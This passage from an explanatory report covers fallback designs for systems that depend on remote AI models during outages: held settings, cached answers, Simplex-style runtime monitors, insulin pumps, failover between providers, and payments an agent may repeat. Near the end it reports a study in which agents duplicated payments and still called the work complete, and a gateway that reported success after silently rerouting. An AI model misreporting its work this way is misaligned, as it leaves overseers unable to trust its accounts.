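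A hold can have an expiry time, after which the controller takes another action. For example, it might hold for 15 minutes and then shut the valve, by which time the tank would be at most 82.5% full. Rosemount's controllers have a timer of this kind. When the incoming setpoint goes bad, the device waits for a set time and then either moves the valve to a preset value or leaves it where it is, depending on which the engineer chose.

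The timer should restart only when a valid answer arrives, not on a heartbeat alone. Its length should also depend on the current tank level. If the service returns one valid answer when the tank is at 75% and then fails again, the margin is only 15 points and the worst-case hold is 10 minutes.

These times are short compared with the one-hour median duration that Chu and colleagues found for public incidents, some of which lasted more than ten hours. A valve with a 30-point margin could be held for ten hours only if drift stayed at or below 0.05 points a minute. Most equipment can therefore hold its last position through missed answers and brief slowdowns, but needs another fallback for an outage.

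Storing a plan can extend the hold. Schenato mentions controllers that send a series of future commands in each message, so the actuator can use them in order if the next message doesn't arrive. A remote model could likewise send the tank's settings for the next hour. This takes more computing and bandwidth, and the plan won't reflect anything that happens after the model makes it.

### Beds that stayed hot

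Eight Sleep sells a mattress cover called the Pod, which pumps heated or cooled water through tubes under the sleeper. An AI model adjusts the temperature through the night using the Pod's sensors (Fortune, 2026). The company also sells a motorised base that raises and lowers the bed.

At around 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, Eight Sleep's cloud provider, cut users off from the app that controls their beds. The company's Pod beds had no offline mode and stayed on whatever setting was last active, according to Dexerto's *AWS crash causes $2,000 Smart Beds to overheat and get stuck upright* (2025). One owner's bed was stuck nine degrees above room temperature, and another's at an incline. Amazon announced that all its services were back to normal at 6:01 p.m., some 15 hours after the trouble began, but Eight Sleep still listed some devices and accounts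 as affected, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported.

The accounts come mostly from social media, and some describe beds that did not just hold their last setting. One user quoted by BNN Bloomberg wrote that one side of the bed had "set itself to 110 f", about 43 °C, and would not turn down. That could have been an earlier command taking effect or a separate fault. Dexerto also mentions beds that stopped cooling or became completely unresponsive.

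The bed's last setting was a poor guide because a sleeper's needs change through the night. Warmth that is pleasant at bedtime may be unbearable four hours later. Similarly, an insulin dose that suited the last meal may be wrong later, so an insulin pump falls back on a preset rate. The bed's last setting could also have expired after half an hour without contact with the service, returning the bed to a neutral temperature.

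The people in the beds knew what was wrong but had no easy way to fix it. Some couldn't log in to the app, and the news site Mugglehead quoted a Reddit user who complained that even the buttons on the side of the bed wouldn't work. *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*, from 404 Media, describes a woman who unplugged hers from the wall. A manual override has to work without the failed service, including its login, and the user should be able to find it half asleep in the dark. Unplugging the bed doesn't depend on the service, but it may leave the bed stuck in a raised position.

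Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised on the Monday evening, and the company began shipping an "outage mode" on the Tuesday. *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that the app can now connect directly to the bed over Bluetooth. During a cloud outage, users can turn the bed on or off, change its temperature, lower the base flat and silence an alarm. They can't save new alarms, and the bed won't switch itself on at bedtime. Automatic adjustment stops because the bed can't reliably detect sleep stages without the company's servers.

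The speed of the repair suggests that the override was missing more because of priorities than because it was hard to build. The new mode starts automatically when a bed loses Wi-Fi for five minutes, but in a cloud outage the company's staff have to enable it for the affected beds, so a sleeper may have to wait until they notice the problem. A bed that tracked how long it had been out of contact with the servers could offer the controls without waiting for staff.

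### Stored answers from a model

Software can hold its last state too, by saving a model's answers and reusing them. A help desk that has already answered "How do I reset my password?" can give the saved answer during an outage, and most users won't notice. Many companies already reuse answers to save money through semantic caching, which matches a new question to an earlier one with a similar meaning.

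The difficulty is again how long the hold is safe. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, studied answers that a model had based on web pages. They downloaded the pages behind thousands of questions, fetched them again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days, and checked which had changed. From this they estimated a half-life for each type of question, the time in which half of the pages change. Their estimate of the risk for a stored answer is:

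chance that it is out of date = 1 − 0.5^(1.5 × age ÷ half-life)

The formula includes a factor of 1.5 because answers tend to go stale faster than individual pages. Mansoor and colleagues accept a 10% risk for a stored answer, and rearranging the formula gives the age at which the answer reaches that level.

| Type of question | Half-life | Age at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 53 hours |
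| Company facts and policies | 16 days | 39 hours |
| News and finance | 15 hours | 91 minutes |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |

Traffic and weather answers were assumed to have a half-life of 30 seconds and are never reused. The limits are cautious, because many changes to a page are cosmetic. A small language model classified only 34.3% of the 396 changes it judged as affecting the answer.

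In their tests, estimating the risk with the formula led to out-of-date material being served in 3.3% of reuses, against 14.9% for a standard method that gives each type of question a fixed lifetime. But their system is meant to save money, and when the risk is too high it asks the model for a new answer, which isn't possible during an outage. It could still show the user the stored web pages, or an old answer with its date.

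The system may also reuse an answer that was stored for a slightly different question. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of asking for the price of an iPhone 16 and the price of an iPhone 16 Pro. They collected 20 pairs of questions that looked alike but needed different answers, and matching by similarity alone would have confused all 20. An extra check on the names in each question caught 15. A hospital tool that mixed up two patients this way could do serious harm, so it should reuse an answer only when the patient and every relevant detail are identical.

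Stale answers do harm mainly because they look current. A customer who sees yesterday's refund policy with no date on it has no reason to doubt it. The risk is greater with agents, since they act on answers without a person reading them. If a shop's agent stores the answer "12 in stock" at nine o'clock and keeps relying on it during an outage, it may have sold 30 units by noon.

Reusing a stored decision is riskier than reusing a stored fact. If a screening model approved a payment to a supplier, reusing that approval for a second invoice amounts to failing open, because nothing has checked the new invoice. Reusing an employee's access approval after the company has withdrawn that access is also failing open. A program can reuse a saved explanation of the expenses policy for days, but it should get a new decision before it pays an expense.

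## Reverting to simple local rules

A simple rule can respond to events during an outage, unlike a held valve position or a stored answer. On the chemical tank, the local controller could go back to a single rule that keeps the level at 60%. The rule needs no network, and the tank won't overflow. But the rule doesn't account for tomorrow's orders or the price of electricity, so the plant will earn less than it would under the remote model.

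The argument for falling back on simple local rules is that an engineer can check a rule that fits on one page, but nobody can check a large neural network in every situation it might encounter. If the simple rule can always take over in time, the network's errors and outages reduce performance without making the system unsafe. Lui Sha made this argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button sensibly, so the pump has to stay safe however the patient presses it.

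### The Simplex architecture

Sha's design, called Simplex, has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. In each control cycle:

1. The complex controller sends a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by carrying it out.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the command goes through.
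4. If it couldn't, or if no command arrives in time, the simple controller takes over.

The monitor only has to check that each command leaves the machine in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. It doesn't have to judge whether the command is a good one, which is often impossible. A machine that starts in this region stays there, because the monitor rejects any command that would take it out and the simple controller, by definition, never takes it out.

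This suits outages because they can begin at any moment, and the machine is always in a state that the simple controller can handle.

The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate this with a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. If the simple controller's only rule is to brake, the car is recoverable when its distance from the wall is at least

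*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with half a second of delay and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres for the delay and 40 for the braking. If the monitor switches at 45 metres instead of 50, the car hits the wall at about 25 km/h. Five metres earlier it would have stopped just short.

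An outage makes the distance longer, because the car keeps following its last command until the timeout expires.

| Situation at 72 km/h | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Dry road, immediate switch | 50 m |
| Wet road (half the deceleration), immediate switch | 90 m |
| Dry road, 2-second timeout at steady speed | 90 m |
| Dry road, 2-second timeout, last command was to speed up at 2 m/s² | 114 m |

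A monitor designed only to catch wrong commands might use the 50-metre figure, but one that must also handle a remote model that stops responding needs 114 metres, and more in the rain. The designer can shorten the timeout, slow the car down or accept that the monitor will take over from the remote model earlier, but the calculation has to include the waiting time.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance and store it, or the monitor can simulate the simple controller's recovery in every cycle and check that it ends in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues explain that storing the region reduces computation on the machine but becomes impractical for complicated systems. Simulation works better in a changing environment, but its predictions become less reliable as the recovery gets longer.

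### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, because the checking happens while the aircraft flies. One such system is in service on F-16 fighters, where the "complex controller" is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

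Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path that this one manoeuvre would follow, and performs the manoeuvre when that path would meet the terrain plus a buffer. To decide how late the system could wait, its designers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a recovery wouldn't annoy an alert pilot if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

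ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance on drones, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the revision while it was in progress. The monitor, the switch and the simple controller (the "recovery function") must all meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, the designer must show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or keep the aircraft out of those conditions.

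According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), manufacturers can upgrade the complex function after certification with little new approval work. That would matter a lot for a system built on a remote model, since providers change and retire models on their own schedule. An appendix to the standard applies the method to a machine-learning autopilot. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can take the controls as a second backup.

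### Simplex for neural networks

Researchers have since used neural networks as the complex controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a network and its backup on a single chip, split into two isolated halves. One half ran the network under Linux, which they treated as untrustworthy. The other handled the sensors, the motors, the monitor and the simple controller. For the task of balancing an upright pendulum, they calculated the recoverable region. A small rover with a camera was too complicated for that, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both experiments the fallback prevented failures that the network would have caused.

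These are laboratory machines, and the neural network ran a few millimetres from its backup, not in a distant data centre. But the timing problem is similar, because software for running neural networks is fast on average and unpredictable in the worst case. The same switch handles both late and wrong answers. *NetSimplex* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2013) had earlier extended Simplex to control systems that run over a communication network.

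Some recent work addresses how much the simple controller should be able to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it only has to keep the system safe, not match the complex controller's function. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out a drawback of most such designs for cars, which guard against collisions and leaving the road but don't check whether the car can still finish its trip. A car can therefore pass every safety check and still strand its passenger. China's June draft would require on-board driving after a lost link, which demands more of the fallback than a rule that only brakes.

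### Insulin pumps

Many people with diabetes rely on a simple local rule when their automated insulin pump loses contact with its sensor. The sensor measures glucose under the skin, and an algorithm on the device uses the readings to raise or lower the basal rate, the slow background supply of insulin. In the Omnipod 5, for instance, the pump worn on the body receives the readings and adjusts the dose, according to Omnipod's quick start guide. A cloud outage therefore doesn't stop the algorithm, but losing the radio link to the sensor cuts off the readings it needs.

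Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* explains that when the pump loses its link, the algorithm carries on for up to 20 minutes. The pump then delivers the basal rate programmed in the user's settings, limited to 3 units an hour, until the link returns. Stopping insulin would be dangerous because people with type 1 diabetes always need some, and holding the last rate could be risky because the algorithm might have just raised it for a meal. The preset rate is a reasonable guess for a typical hour.

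The fallback rule is still a guess, and the user loses some protection. For example, with its exercise setting on, the insulin pump pauses insulin when it predicts a glucose level of 4.4 mmol/L or below, according to UCLH, a London hospital trust. Without sensor data, the pump makes no automatic adjustments, so the user has to watch for low glucose.

Medtronic's MiniMed 780G insulin pump can set the basal rate from its record of past insulin delivery instead of sensor readings. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* says that the pump may leave automated mode after four hours of this. The user may then have to enter a blood glucose reading before automation resumes. The pump in effect has two simple rules, one based on recent insulin delivery and the other on fixed settings.

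The US Food and Drug Administration's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires pumps that take commands from other devices to keep therapy safe when communication is interrupted, lost or re-established. Its example is reverting to a safe, pre-programmed rate. Manufacturers must also test how the pump handles commands, malfunctions and blockages that occur while communication is down. Covering re-established communication is sensible because a dose command that arrives an hour late may be worse than one that never arrives.

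### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2018 Google let an AI system in the cloud control the cooling of several of its data centres. Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent back the settings it predicted would use the least energy within its safety limits. A 2016 version had only recommended settings, and the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work.

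Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safety mechanisms. The cloud system discarded actions it had low confidence in, and the local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant then returned gradually, to avoid sudden changes, to the rules and heuristics that had run it before. The mechanisms also included constant communication between the cloud and the plant, but Gamble and Gao don't say how long communication could be lost before the plant reverted, or how often it had to revert.

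The AI's improvement over historical performance, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. If the link had been down for 0.5% of the year, about 44 hours, and the old rules had run the plant for those hours, Google would have lost savings equal to 30% × 0.5% = 0.15% of its yearly cooling energy. Few fallbacks lose so little. This one did because the rules had run the same equipment for years and only had to be safe and tolerably efficient.

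### Substitutes for software

Simplex works for software too, when a program can check the answer with little computation. In Sha's example of sorting a list, engineers have verified a slow program but can't verify a fast one. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange items but not add, delete or change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program misses its deadline or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the same design would work if the fast program were a remote AI model.

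*GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to software agents for engineering and operations. Learned agents do the work, their actions pass through a rules engine, and conventional solvers that engineers have already validated serve as the fallback. This suits calculations such as predicting an orbit. It is harder to apply to a model that summarises a patient's notes, because there is no quick way to check a summary for omissions and no simple program that writes a good one.

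For sorting and labelling tasks, a company can keep the rule-based classifier that its AI model replaced as a fallback. Suppose a help desk gets 1,000 emails a day and a remote model sends each to the right team. If the old keyword rules got 70% right, using them for everything would misdirect 300 emails. A better fallback acts only when an email contains an unmistakable phrase, such as "cancel my subscription". It might route 400 emails, eight of them wrongly, and leave the other 600 in a queue. These figures are invented, but a rule that handles only the easy cases will often do less harm than one that tries to handle every case.

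A small language model running on the device is another option. It needs no network and can cope with wording that keyword rules miss. But it isn't simple in Sha's sense, because it has far too many parameters for anyone to verify it the way an engineer verifies a sorting program, so its output still needs a check. It works best when its output is limited to a short list of tolerable choices. A model that picks one of 12 help-desk teams can do little damage, whereas one that writes free-form refund emails can offer money the company doesn't owe. For a voice assistant, the on-device model might handle timers and lights during an outage but not unlock the front door.

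### When the rules no longer fit

The most serious objection to this fallback is that an organisation may redesign its work around the AI until the old rules are no longer adequate. Suppose a hospital pharmacy stocks enough of a drug for seven days of normal use, orders more when use rises, and receives deliveries three days after ordering. If use suddenly doubles, the stock falls by one day's normal use each day until the larger deliveries start, leaving four days' worth. The hospital then adopts a remote model that predicts surges in demand, and cuts its stock to two days' worth. If a surge comes during an outage, the pharmacy can follow the old rule and still run out of the drug a day before the larger delivery arrives.

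The rule is sound, but the hospital has moved outside the recoverable region, which here means holding at least three days' stock. Sha describes how Boeing dealt with the same problem on the 777. The aircraft has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, and under the normal controller it should stay within the limits that the second can handle. The hospital could likewise let the model choose any stock level of three days or more. That gives up some of the savings, and managers who see the model succeed month after month will be tempted to let stock fall below the minimum.

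Google accepted this kind of tradeoff when it deliberately kept its cooling AI to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The AI had already surprised the operators by learning to use winter weather to make colder water than usual. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, said, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." That improvement is a good reason to use the AI, but it can also widen the gap between the AI and the rules. Each time the AI gets a wider range, someone has to check that the rules can take over from the new extremes.

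### Rules that nobody uses

Fallback settings also go out of date. The MiniMed 780G uses the programmed basal pattern only in manual mode, so a user who rarely leaves automated mode has little reason to update it. The pump now shows a message when this pattern would give more insulin than the user typically needs. Suppose someone programmed 1.2 units an hour two years ago and now needs 0.8. Over an eight-hour night in manual mode, the pump would deliver 3.2 units too many. If each unit lowers that person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the excess is enough to lower it by 160 mg/dL, which could be fatal.

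Tandem's algorithm is less exposed to this. According to a comparison chart from Stony Brook Medicine, the Tandem algorithm raises and lowers the programmed rates, while the 780G calculates its own from the user's total daily insulin. A wrong setting on a Tandem pump therefore affects ordinary days as well, so the user is more likely to notice it.

The 747's control laws were trustworthy partly because they were simple and partly because they had flown for over 25 years. A simple rule that was written for outages and never run since lacks that record of use. It can also go out of date when staff replace a pump or rename a sensor, because it still refers to the old one. Running the rule all the time and logging what it would have done can reveal a broken sensor name within a day, rather than during an outage. Staff also need to let the rule control the plant now and then, because a logged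 command doesn't prove that the valve will respond.

### When the switch fails

Simplex makes the monitor and the switch safety-critical. If the model service fails 75 times a year, in line with Chu and colleagues' incident rate, and the switch fails to act once in 1,000 times, the machine will be without a working controller about once every 13 years. If the switch fails once in 100 times, that will happen about every 16 months.

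Sha's design therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller runs on time, and that it works despite the faults the designers planned for. A switch that runs on the model provider's servers fails the first requirement. So does one that runs on the controller's only processor, if the software waiting for the remote model can freeze the switch.

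A monitor can also switch when it shouldn't. Hobbs and colleagues report a pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Bad data could be worse, since a faulty navigation unit might make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive when a system it depends on has failed. That is acceptable in an aircraft because the pilot is usually conscious, but a tank with no operator would need a monitor that acts when such a system fails.

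If the service keeps failing and recovering, control switches back and forth between the model and the simple controller. This can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable on its own, and frequent switching wears out valves. The usual fix is a latch, which keeps the simple controller in charge until a separate condition is met. For the tank, that condition might be ten minutes of valid answers in a row, and the plant loses very little by waiting.

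Designers can also avoid most of the switching by having the remote model send only a target level while the local rule runs the valve all the time. The target still has to expire and return to 60%, and the software that resets it can fail. If that happens, the local rule keeps the tank at the last target, which is much safer than having no controller.

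## Switching to another model or provider

Simple rules can control a valve, but they can't draft a contract or repair a program. A second language model usually can, so the natural fallback for text and software work is failover, which means switching automatically from the failed service to a substitute. The substitute may be the same model on another company's servers. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes how Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents, switches from OpenAI to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud if OpenAI fails. The substitute may also be a different model, either from another provider or on the user's own machine. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* explains that the agent program Hermes accepts either kind.

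Users often won't notice the switch. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, which a different model wrote. They tried all 72 ordered pairings of nine models on two tests, and on each test at least three quarters of the switches made no statistically significant difference. With 200 conversations per pairing, they could have missed a difference of a few points.

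Even a weaker substitute model can finish much of the work. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, gave coding agents real bug reports and swapped the model partway through. When Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 took over from Opus 4.7, the agent solved 87% as many tasks as Opus did alone. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna took over from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 94% as many. A substitute of similar strength should lose less, as long as the same fault hasn't taken down both services.

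### From timeout to failover

A help desk's software might ask a remote model to draft replies and wait up to 10 seconds for each one. If nothing arrives, it would try again, because many faults are brief or affect only some requests. Hermes retries after a server fault or a rate limit, but it switches to another model or provider immediately when the service rejects its key or can't find the model.

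Each retry should wait longer than the one before, perhaps 1 second, then 2, then 4, which is called exponential backoff. Engineers also randomize the delays, which is called jitter. If 1,000 programs fail together and all wait exactly 4 seconds, the service gets 1,000 requests at once as it is recovering. If each program instead retries at a random moment within those 4 seconds, the service gets about 250 requests a second. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a test in which 100 agents met the same simulated fault and retried together, using up the provider's rate limit in every round. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, found that retries at fixed intervals can also lock every client out of a backup that has a strict request limit.

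Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them independently. If the help desk's software, the maker's server and a gateway in front of the model each try every request three times, one click produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to a service that is already failing. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example with five layers, where the load grows 243 times.

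Some tools retry by default, so developers can get this multiplication without choosing it. AWS's *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x* says that Amazon's toolkit for Java programs makes three attempts in total unless the developer changes the setting. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises cloud customers to retry at only one level, which would cut the 27 requests in the help-desk example to three.

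If the software tries the main service three times, for 10 seconds each with pauses of 1 and 2 seconds, a user waits 33 seconds before it switches to the substitute. A circuit breaker spares later users that wait. While the breaker is closed, requests go to the main service and the breaker counts failures. If failures pass a threshold, the breaker opens and requests go straight to the substitute. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through to the main service. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again. Agentforce's breaker opens when at least 40% of the traffic to OpenAI fails within 60 seconds, and it resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered.

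Amazon's engineers are wary of circuit breakers because an open breaker puts the system into a mode that is hard to test and can slow its recovery. They prefer to limit retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token, and once the tokens run out, the program can retry only at the fixed rate at which they refill. The objection to circuit breakers is weaker when a substitute model is available, since an open breaker then redirects work instead of refusing it. But the route to the substitute can break unnoticed, like a fallback rule that nobody runs, so developers should send perhaps 1% of ordinary traffic through it every day.

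### Slowdowns and false switches

A slowdown is harder to detect than an outage, because a client can't tell a delayed answer from a long one that is still being generated. Amazon's engineers choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of normal requests stay within. Developers using an AI model need a separate timeout for each task, because a one-word label may take under a second and a long report a minute. If the timeout is too close to the normal response time, a small slowdown pushes most requests past it, clients resend them, and the extra load can turn the slowdown into an outage.

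The breaker's threshold involves a similar tradeoff. If 30% of requests time out, a breaker set at 40% stays closed, and nearly a third of users wait through at least one timeout. A 5% threshold would open the breaker in that case, but an application that sends 20 requests a minute reaches 5% with one failed request.

A circuit breaker tuned for a large chat service is too slow for the tank. The tank's controller sends 12 requests a minute, so a breaker with a 40% failure threshold trips only after five failures. In the worst case, the fifth request times out 33 seconds after the slowdown begins. The switch and the valve take another 16 seconds, which makes 49 seconds in all, but the tank overflows after 40.

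A false switch lowers quality if the substitute is worse, and it also costs money. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and Nous Research puts the discount at roughly 75 to 90%. The substitute has no stored copy of the conversation, so it reads the whole history at full price, which is four to ten times the discounted rate. The main model may also have to reread the history at full price when the conversation returns to it.

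If an answer is late, Agentforce sends a second request in parallel, uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other. This partly avoids having to decide whether a slow service has failed. It normally adds little load. If Agentforce waits for a delay that 5% of requests exceed, the service gets 5% more requests. But when a slowdown makes nearly every request late, the load almost doubles. Sending the second request to a different host would avoid that.

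### What gets lost at the switch

A substitute model can continue a conversation only if it receives the earlier messages. Most chat programs send the whole history with every request, but some leave it on the provider's servers, where an outage makes it unavailable. In 750 simulated failovers, Pandey and Singh found that a substitute given the full history recalled facts from earlier in the conversation 99.2% of the time, while one given only the latest message almost never did. They work for a company that sells failover software, and they built the comparison system to discard the history. They say existing gateways forward the identical request, which normally includes the history. Their result is still a useful warning that a program can receive a success code and a fluent answer from a model that has not received the earlier messages.

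Software that translates requests between providers can change other things without notice. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) reports experiments on such tools, using simulated services and the researchers' own accounts. After errors, one gateway sent requests to a different provider and reported an ordinary success. A proxy turned off the safety filters of Google's Gemini without logging the change. Some fallbacks sent login details meant for one provider to another. By 15 October 2026, maintainers had fixed seven of the 26 issues the researchers had reported publicly.

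### Agents that lose their model in mid-task

When an agent loses its model after twenty steps, it has a conversation, perhaps some edited files, and actions already taken in other companies' systems. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's own state, lets a substitute continue from step 20 instead of starting over. *Handoff Debt* (2026) measured the benefit for coding agents that took over interrupted tasks. Agents that received the full record of earlier work along with the files took 57 to 59% fewer steps at the median than agents that received only the files. Those that received written notes took 20 to 46% fewer.

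Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what happened outside the agent. If the agent paid an invoice after its last checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. With ordinary software, the bank might recognise the second request because it is identical to the first. A language model writes the request again and may give it a new reference number, in which case the bank would treat it as a new payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) surveyed 12 major frameworks for building agents and found that none guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. Saving a checkpoint after every action reduces the risk, but the agent can still fail between the action and the save.

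### A payment that may have gone through

Suppose an agent tries to send a supplier $2,000 and the request times out. The agent can't tell whether the bank never received the request, the bank made the payment but its confirmation got lost, or the request is still in a queue and will go through in a minute and a half.

If the agent retries the payment, it may pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an alternative called reconciliation, in which the agent treats the outcome as unknown until it has evidence from the service. The agent checks the bank's list of payments and pays only if this one is missing. That works if the request never arrived or the confirmation got lost. But if the request is still in the queue, the payment isn't on the list yet, so the agent pays again and both payments go through.

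An idempotent action can be repeated without a second effect. Setting a valve to 40% open is idempotent, but opening it 10 percentage points further is not. A bank can make payments idempotent by accepting a unique key that the agent attaches to each payment. The bank makes only one payment per key, and if it receives the key again, it returns the original result. The agent can then repeat the request with the same key until it gets an answer, even if the first request is still in the queue.

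Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in 25,930 simulated tasks with nine models and twelve kinds of fault. When the confirmation of an action was lost but the agent could check whether it had gone through, the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of tasks. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56%. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of the lost-confirmation cases, so falling back to a smaller model makes a double payment more likely. In 90% of the tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported the work as complete.

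Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when Li let every such action accept a key, with no other change. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or made up a new one for the retry. The program around the model should therefore create the key and save it in the checkpoint before sending the payment, so that a substitute model uses the same key.

Waiting before checking also helps if the agent knows how long a request can stay in the queue. When every delayed request went through after 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes did the job exactly once 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even agents that waited an hour did so only 84% of the time.

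Many tools don't accept keys, and an agent often can't tell which ones do. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The standard has labels that describe a tool's behaviour, but they are coarse hints that can't fully express any of the properties needed for safe recovery. For now, developers have to check each tool to find out what happens when an agent repeats an action.

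### Knowing what happened

An idempotency key stops a second payment, but it doesn't show whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested the two separately. Xu collected 96 responses from two language models to 24 invented cases. Each response proposed an action, such as adding an alert, updating a support ticket or changing a case's status. Xu then replayed these proposals through several versions of a runtime, the program that carries out an agent's actions, and injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes just after an action. The target system kept a separate record of what had happened. The study ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

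The full version of the runtime recorded each action in a ledger before carrying it out and gave it a stable key that the target recognised. After a crash, it queried the target to find out what had happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated deliveries, it never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117.

Xu then removed parts of the full version to see what each one did. Without reconciliation, the runtime still made no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. An agent running this version won't pay the supplier twice, but it can't confirm to the supplier that the payment went through. Without the ledger and the functions tied to it, the runtime had no record of completion for any of 170 actions that had taken effect, and it recovered correctly in 200 of 300 trials instead of all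 300.

In a later test with lost or late responses, the simpler versions repeated actions in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. All the repeats involved alerts and tickets. Status changes never repeated, because the target accepted a change only from the expected status. A payment system could prevent repeat payments in the same way, by paying an invoice only while it is marked unpaid.

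On Windows, these protections slowed the runtime from 20.6 actions a second in the simplest version to 3.0. The slowdown hardly matters for an agent that takes several seconds to choose each action. A bigger drawback is that the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its evidence. Leaving actions unresolved is sensible for payments but a poor choice for urgent alerts.

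Xu wrote both the runtime and the target, ran each test on a single machine and reused the same 24 cases, so the thousands of trials are much weaker evidence than they sound. The simpler versions also had no recovery procedure, which explains part of the gap. Still, databases have long relied on recording an action before taking it, so the direction of the results is easier to trust than their size.

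### How different models react to the same error

Agents also have to decide whether to retry, and models differ in how they do this. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (*Same Error, Different Recovery*, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three types of error: temporary ones, ones the agent could fix by changing its request, and permanent ones such as denied access. They varied where the error message appeared in the conversation, whether the failed request stayed visible, and whether the error message came with a sentence of guidance.

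In the first experiment, five of the six models repeated the request after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases when the error stayed where tools normally put it. When a note restated the error, the same five almost always did the right thing after temporary and fixable errors. But the version of the note that worked best overall replaced the failed request, and Llama-3.1-8B kept trying after permanent errors when given that version. Adding an instruction not to call any tool again didn't stop it in any of 60 cases. Placing the note in a new message after the failed request stopped it in 59 of 60.

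The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the ordinary message, 2% when the note replaced the failed request, and 100% when the note came in a new message. A format that works for an agent's main model could therefore leave its substitute in an endless loop.

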